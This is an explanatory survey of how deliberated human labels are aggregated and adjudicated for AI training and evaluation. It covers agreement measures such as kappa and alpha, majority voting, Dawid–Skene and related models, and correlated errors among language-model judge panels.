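# Aggregating and adjudicating deliberated labels: what raises agreement, and whether it makes labels more accurate

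## What deliberated labels are and what agreement measures

A deliberated label is a judgment that a person reaches after extended thought, research or discussion, and that a project records to train or test an AI system. Examples are a fact-checker's verdict on a politician's claim and a lawyer's ranking of two draft contracts after an hour's reading. Most labels take far less effort, as when someone looks at a photograph and types "cat", or skims two chatbot replies and clicks on the better one.

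Deliberated labels are expensive, and raters (anyone who assigns labels, from crowd workers to specialists) often still disagree after careful thought. Projects try to reduce disagreement with written guidelines, training, discussion, another judge for disputed items, or statistics that estimate which raters to trust. The usual evidence that these methods work is higher agreement. It is much harder to tell whether the labels have also moved closer to what careful reflection would conclude, because raters can agree more without being more accurate.

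### Why anyone pays for slow judgments

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) made an early case for collecting slow judgments. They call a judgment fast if it takes roughly thirty seconds or less and comes easily. A slow judgment may involve careful reasoning, research, experiments or discussion with other people. A student can notice within thirty seconds that a video lecture's sound is inaudible, but finding the factual errors in a polished lecture might take five hours of checking sources. A recommendation system that learns from clicks and likes mostly learns fast judgments, but the student wants recommendations based on slow ones.

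At five hours each, a million deliberated labels would take about 2,500 working years. Evans and colleagues therefore proposed collecting a few slow judgments and many fast ones, and training a model to predict the slow from the fast. A quick guess often approximates the considered answer. Further thought hardly changes it when a question is very easy or hopelessly hard, so a model that could recognise those questions could use the quick label in place of the slow one. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, the project page of Ought, the research organisation that ran the work with Oxford University, describes quick judgments as "noisy labels" for the slow ones.

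AI safety also motivated the project. One proposal for aligning a capable system with human wishes is to have it act as a person would, which is attractive only if the system copies people's considered decisions. Evans's talk slides, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, describe an agent that takes whichever action people would approve of most after slow judgment.

More recent work suggests that a quick label can be an accident of the moment, which is worse than noise because no model could recover a considered judgment from it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets of the kind used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot on people's ratings of its replies. Filtering out the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. In the experiments of *Aligning to Illusions*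 (2026), raters failed to notice when the researchers swapped their stated preferences. One remedy that paper suggests is to require raters to state their criteria before they commit to an answer. Neither result shows that a slower label would have been better.

### Three time limits, one question

To test their idea, Evans and colleagues needed both kinds of judgment from the same person on the same question, which existing datasets did not have. For instance, reviewers' scores for academic papers come with no record of how long the reviewer spent on the paper.

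The team gave volunteers two tasks. In the first, volunteers compared quantities by rough estimation, which physicists call Fermi estimation, without looking anything up. One question was whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. In the second, they judged whether statements by US politicians and journalists were true, and could search the web. The answers came from the fact-checking site Politifact. Volunteers gave their judgments as probabilities in both tasks. On the estimation questions, they had 15 seconds for a first answer, another 60 seconds to revise it, and then another 180. On the political statements, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The team collected 18,577 judgments on 2,379 estimation questions and 7,974 judgments on 1,769 statements.

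People often answered 50% at first and moved towards one side or the other with more time, while confident first answers tended not to change. Slow judgments were significantly more accurate on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped. Part of the reason may be that people could stop early, so some "slow" judgments took only half a minute. The median volunteer also answered only five questions per task, too few to separate skill from luck.

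The prediction results were modest. Evans and colleagues scored each model by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the one the person gave, so lower is better. Guessing 50% every time scored 0.138 on the estimation questions and 0.137 on the political ones. A regression that pooled all the judgments on a question, regardless of who made them, scored 0.098 and 0.123. When nearly all the slow judgments were hidden from the training data, the same regression scored 0.114 and 0.127. The quick judgments therefore helped somewhat with prediction, though on the political statements even the full training data gave only a small improvement over guessing. Evans and colleagues concluded that the dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground.

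They also gave another model the correct answers. For each person, it predicted the average probability that people assign to true statements if the statement was true, or to false statements if it was false. On the estimation questions this model scored 0.111, worse than the pooled regression, so other people's judgments predicted a person's considered answer better than the truth did. On the political statements the truth did better, 0.112 against 0.123. Much of the advantage on the estimation questions must come from shared uncertainty, since everyone hovers near 50% on a hard question. But on some questions the average error against the correct answer exceeded 0.25, the score of someone who always says 50%, which means that people leaned the wrong way together.

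Deliberated labels are now routinely used to test AI systems. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare work from their own occupations, some by people and some by AI models, without telling them which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI, where the team works, trained a grading model to imitate these verdicts. The model agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Models have been less successful at predicting how a public would deliberate. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) built language-model agents from the survey records of 498 respondents to a 2017 South Korean poll about two nuclear reactors. The agents did not reproduce the real panel's initial opinions or the way those opinions changed.

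### One item from guidelines to final label

Suppose a company wants to know which of its chatbot's medical replies are harmful. In one reply, the chatbot told a user with high blood pressure that a common cold remedy is safe to take.

Before anyone labels that reply, the company writes guidelines, which might say that a reply is harmful if a person who followed it could be injured. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) describes the standard procedure as a loop. Several people label a sample independently, the project team looks at where they differ and rewrites the guidelines, and this repeats until the raters are consistent enough. Full-scale labelling starts only then, often with one rater per item. Many projects add calibration training, in which raters practise on examples and get feedback, so that they all apply one standard.

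Two raters label the cold-remedy reply. The first finds it courteous and cautious and marks it "fine". The second looks up the remedy, learns that it contains a decongestant that can raise blood pressure, and marks it "harmful". These are first-pass labels because neither rater has seen the other's answer or reasons.

The company can resolve the disagreement by aggregation, combining labels by a formula. It might collect labels from several more raters and take the majority label, or fit a statistical model such as Dawid–Skene, which estimates each rater's error rates and the true labels together. It can also use adjudication, where the two raters discuss the item or a third person decides. Either way, the dataset contains one final label, often with no record that the raters disagreed.

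*AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used much the same procedure for its benchmark, which audits the decisions of language models that trade Chinese shares in a simulated account. Two of the authors, both with academic backgrounds in finance, labelled the trades independently under shared criteria. Two outside practitioners then joined them to review the disagreements and settle on a consensus label. The team reported agreement on the labels from before that review, which is the right time to measure it, because agreement measured after discussion partly reflects the discussion. Artstein and Poesio, in their 2008 survey *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that when raters confer, nobody can tell from the resulting data whether the labels are reproducible.

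### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, or raw agreement, which is the share of items on which two raters chose the same label. Its weakness is that raters agree on some items by luck, and on many when one label is very common. In a biology example from Artstein, a text had over 19,000 words and symbols, of which about 200 belonged to passages where a gene changes its name. If two raters had each marked 200 words and symbols with no overlap, their raw agreement would still have been 98%.

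Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. Write Ao for the observed agreement and Ae for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Then

kappa = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae).

The denominator is the largest possible improvement over chance agreement, and the numerator is the improvement the raters achieved. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Ae is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their own usual proportions.

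In a hypothetical example, two raters label each reply in two batches of 100 chatbot replies as "fine" or "harmful". In the lopsided batch, both raters label 85 replies "fine" and 5 "harmful". They disagree on the other 10, with each rater labeling five of those "harmful". In the balanced batch, both raters label 45 replies "fine" and 45 "harmful", and they disagree on the other 10 with the same even split.

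| Batch | Both "fine" | Both "harmful" | Split | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Balanced | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the lopsided batch, each rater says "fine" 90 times and "harmful" 10 times. By chance they would both say "fine" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of replies and both say "harmful" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so Ae is 0.82 and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. In the balanced batch, each rater uses each label 50 times, so Ae is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

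Ten disputes lower kappa much more in the lopsided batch than in the balanced one. Artstein and Poesio defend this result, and their algebra helps explain it. When two raters use the labels in the same proportions as each other, as they do here, kappa is the rate at which the second rater says "harmful" when the first did, minus the rate at which the second says "harmful" when the first said "fine". In the balanced batch that is 45 out of 50 minus 5 out of 50, or 0.80. In the lopsided batch it is 5 out of 10 minus 5 out of 90, or 0.44. When one rater says "harmful" in the lopsided batch, the other agrees only half the time. Anyone who wants to use the labels to train a filter for harmful replies needs to know that, and it can't be seen from the 90% agreement figure.

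The same thing happens in practice. Liu and colleagues had raters check whether each trading model had described its own holdings and cash correctly; raw agreement was 95.7% and kappa was 0.93. When the raters checked whether a model's successive decisions about a share were coherent, raw agreement was 94.5% but kappa was only 0.49. Of the 1,293 pairs of decisions, the final consensus rated only 70 partially coherent, 27 impossible to determine and none incoherent. Liu and colleagues attribute the low kappa to this imbalance and to real disputes over where "coherent" ends and "partially coherent" begins. Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.94 on the same labels, so a reader who saw only one of the two coefficients could reach nearly the opposite conclusion about how well the raters agreed.

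Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do / De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance (Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*). To calculate De, we pool the labels from all the raters and find how often two labels drawn at random would differ. The lopsided batch has 180 "fine" and 20 "harmful" labels, so two random draws would differ about 18.1% of the time. The raters differed 10% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.10 / 0.181, or about 0.45.

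On a simple table like this, alpha and kappa barely differ. Alpha also works with any number of raters, with missing labels, and with scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. If raters give scores from 1 to 5, alpha can weight each disagreement by the squared difference between the scores, so that a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. Fleiss' kappa, another common coefficient, handles more than two raters and pools their labels in a similar way, but treats every disagreement as equally bad.

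*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) collects several rules of thumb for how high agreement should be. On a widely used scale, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", while others regard an alpha below 0.667 as a sign of unreliable labels. Artstein and Poesio call the choice of threshold "little more than a black art", and the paper concludes that no single threshold suits every setting.

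### Agreement, accuracy and the reflective conclusion

Even a perfect agreement coefficient describes only how raters' labels relate to each other. For example, a pharmacist might establish that four of ten replies about medicines are harmful. Two of the four are plainly reckless, and the other two are calm and polite but overlook a dangerous interaction. Two raters who go by tone will both mark the reckless pair "harmful" and everything else "fine", so their raw agreement is 100% and their kappa is 1. Measured against the pharmacist's answer key (correct answers established independently of the raters), their accuracy is 80%, and they have missed half the harmful replies. A third rater who reads the leaflets and gets all ten right would agree with each of the others on only eight replies, with a kappa of about 0.55, so the most accurate rater would have the lowest agreement.

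A narrow question can also produce high agreement. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.996 among its human raters, whereas Patwardhan and colleagues found 71% raw agreement for whole pieces of work. *MKA* attributes its figure to its scoring criteria, which cover checkable facts such as computed values and required fields. Experts can agree almost perfectly that a spreadsheet has the required columns without judging whether those columns should be required. *MKA* also counts its automated rater as wrong whenever it differs from the human majority. That is probably harmless for such factual checks, but on a contested question the "error rate" would only measure disagreement with the majority.

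Low agreement, however, does limit accuracy. If an item has one correct label and two raters disagree about it, at most one of them is right. So if they agree on a share A of the items, their average accuracy cannot exceed (1 + A) / 2. This limit is 95% for the two batches above and about 85% for the experts in *GDPval*. The *GDPval* figure assumes that every comparison had a right answer, which is doubtful where the experts were weighing style and layout.

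The overall ceiling is too high for rare labels. In the lopsided batch, if the raters were right whenever they agreed and all ten disputed replies were harmful, there were 15 harmful replies and each rater missed a third of them. If the ten disputed replies were all fine instead, half of each rater's "harmful" labels were false alarms.

The ceiling applies to single labels, which explains why specialists seem to contradict each other. Artstein calls reliable labelling "necessary (but not sufficient)" for correct labels, while Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, write that agreement measures are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a good dataset. Artstein is describing a project that tests its raters on a sample and then has one person label each remaining item. Passonneau and Carpenter collect many labels per item and combine them with a statistical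 model. Three raters who are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and who err independently, agree in pairs only 68% of the time, yet their majority is right about 90% of the time. This gain depends on the errors being independent, so a vote would not help raters who all judge by tone.

Answer keys have limits too. Evans and colleagues note that the Politifact verdicts they used as ground truth are themselves especially slow judgments by experts. Some questions can't have a key, such as how useful a given paper is to a researcher's own work. The same team asked researchers this in a third task, but too few took part for the data to be useful. The only standard for such a question is the person's reflective conclusion, meaning the judgment they would settle on given more time, more information and the counter-arguments. This standard differs from accuracy even where a key exists,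 because people can think long and sincerely about the weight of a whale and still get it wrong.

Nobody can observe a reflective conclusion directly, but a deliberative poll is one way to estimate it for a population. Organisers survey a representative group, give it time and resources to consider an issue, and survey it again. Average opinion often shifts substantially. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses these polls as a standard for judging how chatbots influence opinion. An hour of thought may not be enough to reach a reflective conclusion, because people also revise their judgments after living with the consequences (*Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, 2026).

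Changing a label after more thought also doesn't necessarily improve it. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes a finding that when people are forced to wait before judging whether someone has broken a rule, their judgments become more textualist, meaning that they rely more on the rule's wording and less on its purpose. Without an answer key, we would need some further argument to show that the later labels are better.

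## Statistical models: majority voting and estimates of rater quality

Statistical aggregation is the easiest way to settle disagreements, because the raters never have to meet. Majority votes and models such as Dawid–Skene work best when raters make mistakes independently, but deliberation often makes their mistakes correlated.

### Majority voting and Condorcet's result

The main argument for majority voting dates from 1785 and the Marquis de Condorcet. Suppose that every rater has the same probability p of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and that their errors are independent. With three raters, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are, so its accuracy is

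p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If p is 0.7, the majority vote of three raters is right with probability 0.343 + 0.441, or 78%. With five raters this rises to 84%, and with enough of them the vote is almost certain to be right. But if p is below one half, adding raters makes the vote less likely to be right. When p is 0.4, for example, the vote is right 35% of the time with three raters and 32% with five.

No project would knowingly hire raters who are wrong more often than right, but raters who are accurate overall can still be wrong more often than right on some kinds of item. For example, raters who judge 90% of a chatbot's medical replies correctly might judge only 40% of the polite but dangerous ones correctly. A larger panel is more likely to settle on "fine" for those replies, and the overall accuracy figure doesn't show this.

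According to *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023), majority voting can work well when most raters are accurate and their accuracy is similar, but it can do badly when most are inaccurate or when accuracy varies a lot. It also needs a small set of possible labels, because otherwise every rater may choose a different one. When raters give scores on a scale, projects usually average them instead.

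### How many raters an average needs

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average. Let r be the reliability of a single rater's score, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. The average of k independent raters then has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Solving for k gives the number of raters needed to reach a target R:

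k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R)).

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, applied this formula to grant reviews, which are deliberated labels because the reviewer reads a long proposal before scoring it. They collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders, all scored from 1 to 7. After exclusions, the reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 at the Foundation Dam to 0.29 at the Norwegian Cancer Society. The funders averaged between 3.5 and 4.7 reviews per application, which brought the reliability of the mean score to between 0.50 and 0.65.

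A common threshold for "good" reliability is 0.75. At r = 0.29 the formula gives 3 × 0.71 / 0.29 = 7.3, so the Cancer Society would need eight reviewers per application. The Foundation Dam would need 14 or 15 (the study's table and text differ). Few funders or labelling projects could afford that many.

Reliability can be low even when raters give similar scores. The Foundation Dam's reviewers differed from each other less than any other funder's, with scores about half a point from the mean. Their reliability was still the lowest, because the applications all received similar scores and there were few differences between them for the reviewers to agree on. The lopsided batch of chatbot replies had a low kappa for much the same reason.

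Hesselberg and colleagues also calculated that removing every reviewer's general harshness or leniency would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications. If that is typical of deliberated labels, the models below have little to learn from, because they estimate stable differences between raters, such as who is generally harsh or unreliable.

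Spearman–Brown predicts how closely the average rating would match the average from another set of similar raters, so it also can't show whether the average is accurate. If every reviewer favours famous universities, the average of fifteen reviewers' ratings will be very reliable but will still favour famous universities.

### The Dawid–Skene model

A majority vote gives a careless rater the same weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate each rater's errors when nobody knows the correct answers. They applied it to medicine, where patient records contain errors and a patient's "true" response may be unavailable.

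The model describes each rater with a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true label and a column for each label the rater might give. Each cell holds the probability that the rater gives the column's label when the row's label is true. For a yes-or-no question, two numbers determine the whole matrix, such as how often the rater marks harmful replies "harmful" and harmless replies "fine". A rater who flags everything and one who flags nothing might have the same overall accuracy, but their matrices are very different.

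Write p(k) for the share of items whose true label is k, and e(j, k, l) for the probability that rater j gives label l when the true label is k. The model assumes that raters err independently once the true label is fixed. The probability of the labels that one item received is then

sum over k of [ p(k) × product over raters j of e(j, k, label from j) ].

Multiplying this quantity over all the items gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole dataset under a given set of matrices and shares. The aim is to find the matrices and shares that maximize the likelihood. The problem is circular because counting each rater's errors requires the true labels, while working out the probable true labels requires the error rates, and the project has neither.

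The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm gets round this by starting with a guess. It usually takes the majority label on each item as a rough guess at the truth and uses it to make a first estimate of the matrices. It then alternates between two steps, one that re-estimates the true labels and one that re-estimates the matrices.

The E-step holds the matrices fixed and calculates T(i, k), the probability that item i has true label k. For each possible label k, it multiplies p(k) by the relevant cell from each rater's matrix, then divides by the total across labels so that the probabilities add up to 1.

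The M-step holds those probabilities fixed and recalculates the matrices:

e(j, k, l) = (sum of T(i, k) over items that rater j labelled l) / (sum of T(i, k) over all items that rater j labelled).

It also resets p(k) to the average of T(i, k) over all items. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", although it can settle on a local optimum instead of the best solution overall. Zhao (2026) says in a university lecture, *Modeling Annotator Reliability and Label Noise (Part II)*, that it usually takes 5 to 20 rounds.

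Zhao's lecture also works through an M-step. A rater has labelled five posts, whose current probabilities of being positive are 0.10, 0.80, 0.93, 0.05 and 0.90, which add up to 2.78. The rater called the first four "negative", and their probabilities add up to 1.88. Dividing 1.88 by 2.78 gives an estimate that this rater calls positive posts "negative" 68% of the time, so later rounds will give little weight to a "negative" from this rater.

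Suppose a chatbot reply is equally likely to be harmful or harmless before anyone rates it. A rater who is 95% accurate labels it harmful, and two raters who are each 60% accurate label it harmless. If the reply is harmful, the probability of these three labels is 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.152. If it is harmless, the probability is 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.018. The model therefore gives a probability of 0.152 / 0.170, or about 89%, that the reply is harmful, even though the majority labeled it harmless.

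The same calculation can be written as a weighted vote. Qing, Endriss and colleagues show in *Empirical Analysis of Aggregation Methods for Collective Annotation* that if each rater has a single accuracy a, the best weight for their vote on a yes-or-no question is the logarithm of a / (1 − a). This weight is 2.94 for the 95% rater and 0.41 for a 60% rater, so eight 60% raters would all have to agree to outvote the 95% rater.

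In practice, nobody gives the model the 95% figure, so it has to estimate each rater's accuracy from how well that rater's labels agree with everyone else's. This leaves an ambiguity that more data can't resolve. On a yes-or-no question, independent raters who are right 40% of the time produce exactly the same patterns of labels as raters who are right 60% of the time and face the opposite set of true answers. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, call this a label-flip symmetry and deal with it by starting the algorithm from the majority vote, which steers it towards the solution in which most raters are mostly right. That assumption is usually sensible, but it would be false for the polite but dangerous replies.

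### When raters share their errors

Multiplying the raters' probabilities together is correct only if the raters make mistakes independently. In the earlier example of ten replies about medicines, they didn't, because two of the three raters went by tone and gave identical labels. If we fit Dawid–Skene to the three sets of labels, starting from the majority vote, it estimates 100% accuracy for those two raters and 80% for the one who read the leaflet, who was right every time. Further rounds don't change these estimates. Independent raters can agree on every item only if both are always right or both are always wrong, so a model that assumes independence and starts from the majority vote rates the two who agreed as always right.

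In that example the model does no worse than a majority vote, but with more raters it can. Suppose that five raters answer a large set of yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes. Two of the raters confer and always submit the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. The other three work alone, and each is right 80% of the time. A majority vote of all five is right about 85% of the time. Dawid–Skene then goes wrong as follows:

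| Stage | Estimated accuracy of each of the pair | Estimated accuracy of each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 70% | 80% |
| After the majority-vote start | 84% | 78% |
| One round later | 88% | 72% |
| At the end | 100% | 62% |

The pair starts with an advantage because its two votes often decide the majority. After one more round, its combined weight exceeds that of the other three even when those three are unanimous. The final labels are therefore the pair's labels, which are right 70% of the time. A vote of the other three alone would have been right 90% of the time.

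When raters discuss an item before submitting their final labels, the discussion may well correct some of their mistakes, a question the experiments described later address, but they will tend to share the mistakes that remain. Three people who talk until they agree have produced one label, and a model that receives it three times will treat it as three independent confirmations. Hesselberg and colleagues make a similar point about grant panels, where agreement may rise after discussion because of groupthink, deference to authority or anchoring on the first opinion. A rater-quality model should therefore use the labels raters gave before discussion, and a project that also holds discussions should store the group's conclusion separately.

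Raters can share errors without meeting. Zhao's lecture lists shared training and shared guidelines among the causes. If the guidelines wrongly imply that any reply with a disclaimer is safe, every conscientious rater will make the same mistake, and the model's estimates of their quality will be high because they agree. Calibration training carries the same risk, since its purpose is to make raters apply one standard. It may improve the labels, but an increase in the model's confidence afterwards is not evidence of improvement.

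The model also assumes that a rater's habits stay fixed, but people who think hard about a task often change how they do it as they go. Another assumption is that each item has one true label. On a question of values, the model gives a thoughtful rater with minority views the same low score as a careless one, and the "true label" it reports is a weighted consensus.

### Few raters and few items

Projects that collect deliberated labels often have only two or three raters and a few hundred items, which is a poor basis for estimating error rates. Suppose the same two raters answer every yes-or-no question in a dataset. Their answers can form four combinations, and since the shares of these combinations add up to 1, the data supply three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns: the share of items that are truly "yes", and two error rates for each rater. Many solutions therefore fit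 the data equally well, including some in which the first rater is excellent and the second poor, and others in which the reverse is true. With three raters there are seven numbers and seven unknowns, which is just enough to solve for the error rates but leaves no extra data to test whether the raters were independent.

Confusion matrices also grow quickly with the number of labels, so a five-point scale requires estimating 20 error rates for each rater. These rates are harder to estimate when a label is rare. If only ten replies in a batch are truly harmful, the estimate of how often a rater catches harmful replies depends on ten cases, and one missed reply changes it by ten percentage points.

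Even large crowdsourced datasets can have this problem. In one that Qing and colleagues used, 124 of the 164 raters had labelled only 20 items each. The team therefore used a single accuracy for each rater instead of a full matrix. This needs much less data, but a single figure can't distinguish a rater who over-flags from one who under-flags.

Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, measured how Dawid–Skene's advantage over a plain average shrinks when there are fewer items. Five language models scored news summaries, dialogue responses and translations. Ahn compared their combined scores with human ratings by rank correlation, where 1 means an identical ranking, so the results measure agreement with human raters, not accuracy. On the full set of 1,600 summaries, Dawid–Skene reached 0.555 and the plain average 0.521. On random samples of 50 summaries, the figures were 0.529 and 0.526. On samples of 50 translations,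 the plain average was slightly ahead. Ahn then drew 30 other panels of five models at random, and with 50 items the plain average beat Dawid–Skene on all three kinds of text.

Ahn's own method, which estimates fewer numbers per rater, performed better, with 0.550 on the samples of 50 summaries. Its gain over the plain average was larger when some raters agreed with their colleagues much more than others did. A project can check for such differences before it has an answer key, but it can't tell from them whether the raters who agree most are the best or only the most alike.

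### Item difficulty, guessing and gold items

Dawid–Skene treats all items with the same true label as equally hard. GLAD, a model from 2009, adds a difficulty for each item. In the notation of Wullschleger and colleagues, the probability that a rater is right is

1 / (1 + e^(−ability × easiness)).

In GLAD, a rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 55% of the time when the easiness is 0.1. The model can therefore attribute a split vote to a hard item without lowering its estimate of any rater's ability. However, difficulty can only pull a competent rater's accuracy down towards 50%, so GLAD can't represent an item that most competent raters get wrong, which is the kind of item that makes further thought worthwhile.

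Wullschleger and colleagues tested models from educational testing, in which a rater's accuracy depends on their ability minus the item's difficulty and can fall well below one half on a hard item. Such a model could in principle output the label given by a few able raters instead of the majority's. On most of six crowdsourced datasets with known answers, the models' estimates of ability and difficulty correlated highly with estimates from versions that were given the answers. The models' labels were more consistently good than those of most other methods, but the best method varied by dataset.

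MACE, from 2013, models each rater as either knowing the answer and giving it, or guessing according to personal habit, for instance by clicking "fine" most of the time. It estimates how often each rater guesses. This suits crowdsourcing sites, where some people click through tasks for the money. It is less suited to deliberated labels, because someone who researches a question for an hour and reaches the wrong conclusion isn't guessing.

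A project can mix in gold items, whose correct answers it already knows. It can use them to screen out bad raters, or hold their labels fixed at the known answers in the E-step so that the estimates of rater quality depend partly on actual accuracy. GLAD and MACE use only the raters' labels. Gold items add outside information, so they can reveal an error that all the raters share, provided the gold items include the kind of case the raters get wrong.

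Zverev, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used both gold items and Dawid–Skene to build VGGSounder, a benchmark of about 15,000 video clips that records what people can see and hear in each. Crowd workers labelled clips in batches of 20, each including two gold clips. The team rejected any batch that scored below 25% on the gold clips, a low threshold that would catch inattention but few honest mistakes, and merged the remaining labels with Dawid–Skene. The gold answers came from a majority vote of four in-house experts, so the procedure compares crowd workers' labels with another vote.

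### Measured gains over majority voting

Qing and colleagues compared voting rules on three language tasks with expert answers. The largest task had 800 pairs of texts. For each pair, ten crowd workers judged whether the second text followed from the first. Majority voting matched the experts on 85.6% of pairs, and weighting each rater by how often they agreed with the majority raised this to 93.3%. But 65 of the pairs had tied votes, which the team counted as errors. Breaking those ties at random would have brought majority voting to about 89.7%, so about half of the apparent gain came from breaking ties.

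The gains on the other two tasks were small. Weighting raised the match with experts from 81.3% to 82.7% on the meaning of the word "among" in 150 sentences, and from 85.7% to 86.7% on the classification of 300 questions from telephone conversations. Repeating the estimates with the EM algorithm lowered the result on the text pairs to 93.0% and left the result on the sentences unchanged. Qing and colleagues calculated that a vote weighted by each rater's real accuracy would have reached 94.1% on the text pairs, 83.3% on the sentences and 87.0% on the questions, so the simple weights had already captured most of the gain available from this kind of weighting.

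The results are also mixed in *Learning from Crowds with Crowd-Kit* (2021), which compared several methods on standard datasets. On one, GLAD and MACE were about 93% accurate and a simple weighted vote about 90%. On another, the weighted vote was 56% accurate, GLAD 51% and MACE 50%.

How much a model of rater quality improves on majority voting depends mainly on how the raters differ. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example of each method doing better. When a few experts work among many people who answer at random, Dawid–Skene can identify the experts, whereas in a majority vote the random answers outweigh theirs. When each rater is an expert on only one of two types of item, Dawid–Skene can give most of the weight to the experts on one type and mislabel items of the other, so majority voting does better. The second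 situation could arise when a cardiologist and a psychiatrist label the same set of medical replies.

Zhao's lecture varies the quality of the worst of four simulated raters. Dawid–Skene beat majority voting by 1.2 percentage points when that rater was right 70% of the time, and by 12.4 points when the rater was right only 10% of the time. Some of the counts on the slides don't add up, so the pattern is more trustworthy than the exact figures. The pattern suggests that a project with carefully selected and trained raters should expect little improvement from Dawid–Skene.

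### Panels of language models

Language models have made it cheap to add raters, and many projects now use panels of them as judges. Two 2026 studies measured how independent these judges are with a formula from survey sampling, due to Leslie Kish. If the errors of k raters have an average correlation c, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent raters. This is the Spearman–Brown formula with c in place of r and without the r on top. In Spearman–Brown, r is the correlation between two raters' scores, and a high value is good because it means the scores are reliable. Here c is the correlation between their errors, and a high value is bad because it means the raters duplicate each other. Without an answer key nobody can tell the two apart, since raters who agree because both are right look just like raters who agree because both are wrong.

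In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 items from each of three datasets. One dataset was MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On MNLI the average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent raters. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from independent raters with the same error rates. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the models were unanimous, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

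Dawid–Skene couldn't recover the missing accuracy. The table shows Kohli's results beside those of Qing and colleagues. The models' results include those on the third dataset, AlphaNLI (choosing the more plausible of two explanations), and on RewardBench (choosing the better of two chatbot replies).

| Task | Raters | Majority vote | Rater-quality method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text pairs | Crowd workers | 85.6% (about 89.7% with ties split) | 93.3% |
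| Meaning of "among" | Crowd workers | 81.3% | 82.7% |
| Question types | Crowd workers | 85.7% | 86.7% |
| MNLI | Nine language models | 72.0% | 70.7% |
| SNLI | Nine language models | 77.7% | 77.6% |
| AlphaNLI | Nine language models | 88.7% | 89.5% |
| RewardBench | Nine language models | 92.7% | 92.7% |

The method in the upper three rows is the simple agreement weight, and in the lower four it is full Dawid–Skene.

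Kohli also asked the models to reason step by step before answering the MNLI items. The correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46, and the accuracy of the vote fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. However, the answer key was the majority label of 100 human annotators, and Kohli had deliberately included many items on which they disagreed, so a model that reached a better reading than the majority would have been marked wrong. This objection doesn't apply to RewardBench, where the answers are firmer, and there the nine models were equivalent to only 2.0 independent raters.

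For comparison, Kohli estimated that ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. The estimate used labels drawn at random from the 100 each item had received, so copying between raters could not have affected it. The remaining correlation comes from items that lead many people to the same minority answer. So even human raters who never speak to each other are not fully independent, though they seem to be about twice as independent as the models.

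Newer and more accurate models still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three models from different companies: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was 91–93% accurate on RewardBench. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes them worth about 1.4 independent raters, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent raters would. On a set of comparisons about safety, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, below the models' average accuracy of 71%.

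Ignoring shared errors can also change a study's conclusions. Hossain and colleagues used ten judges (five smaller models with two prompts each) to compare two sets of replies on panels of 100 items. One significance test treated all 1,000 votes as independent observations, and another counted each item once. In one category of RewardBench, 28% of the panels showed a significant difference only on the test that counted every vote.

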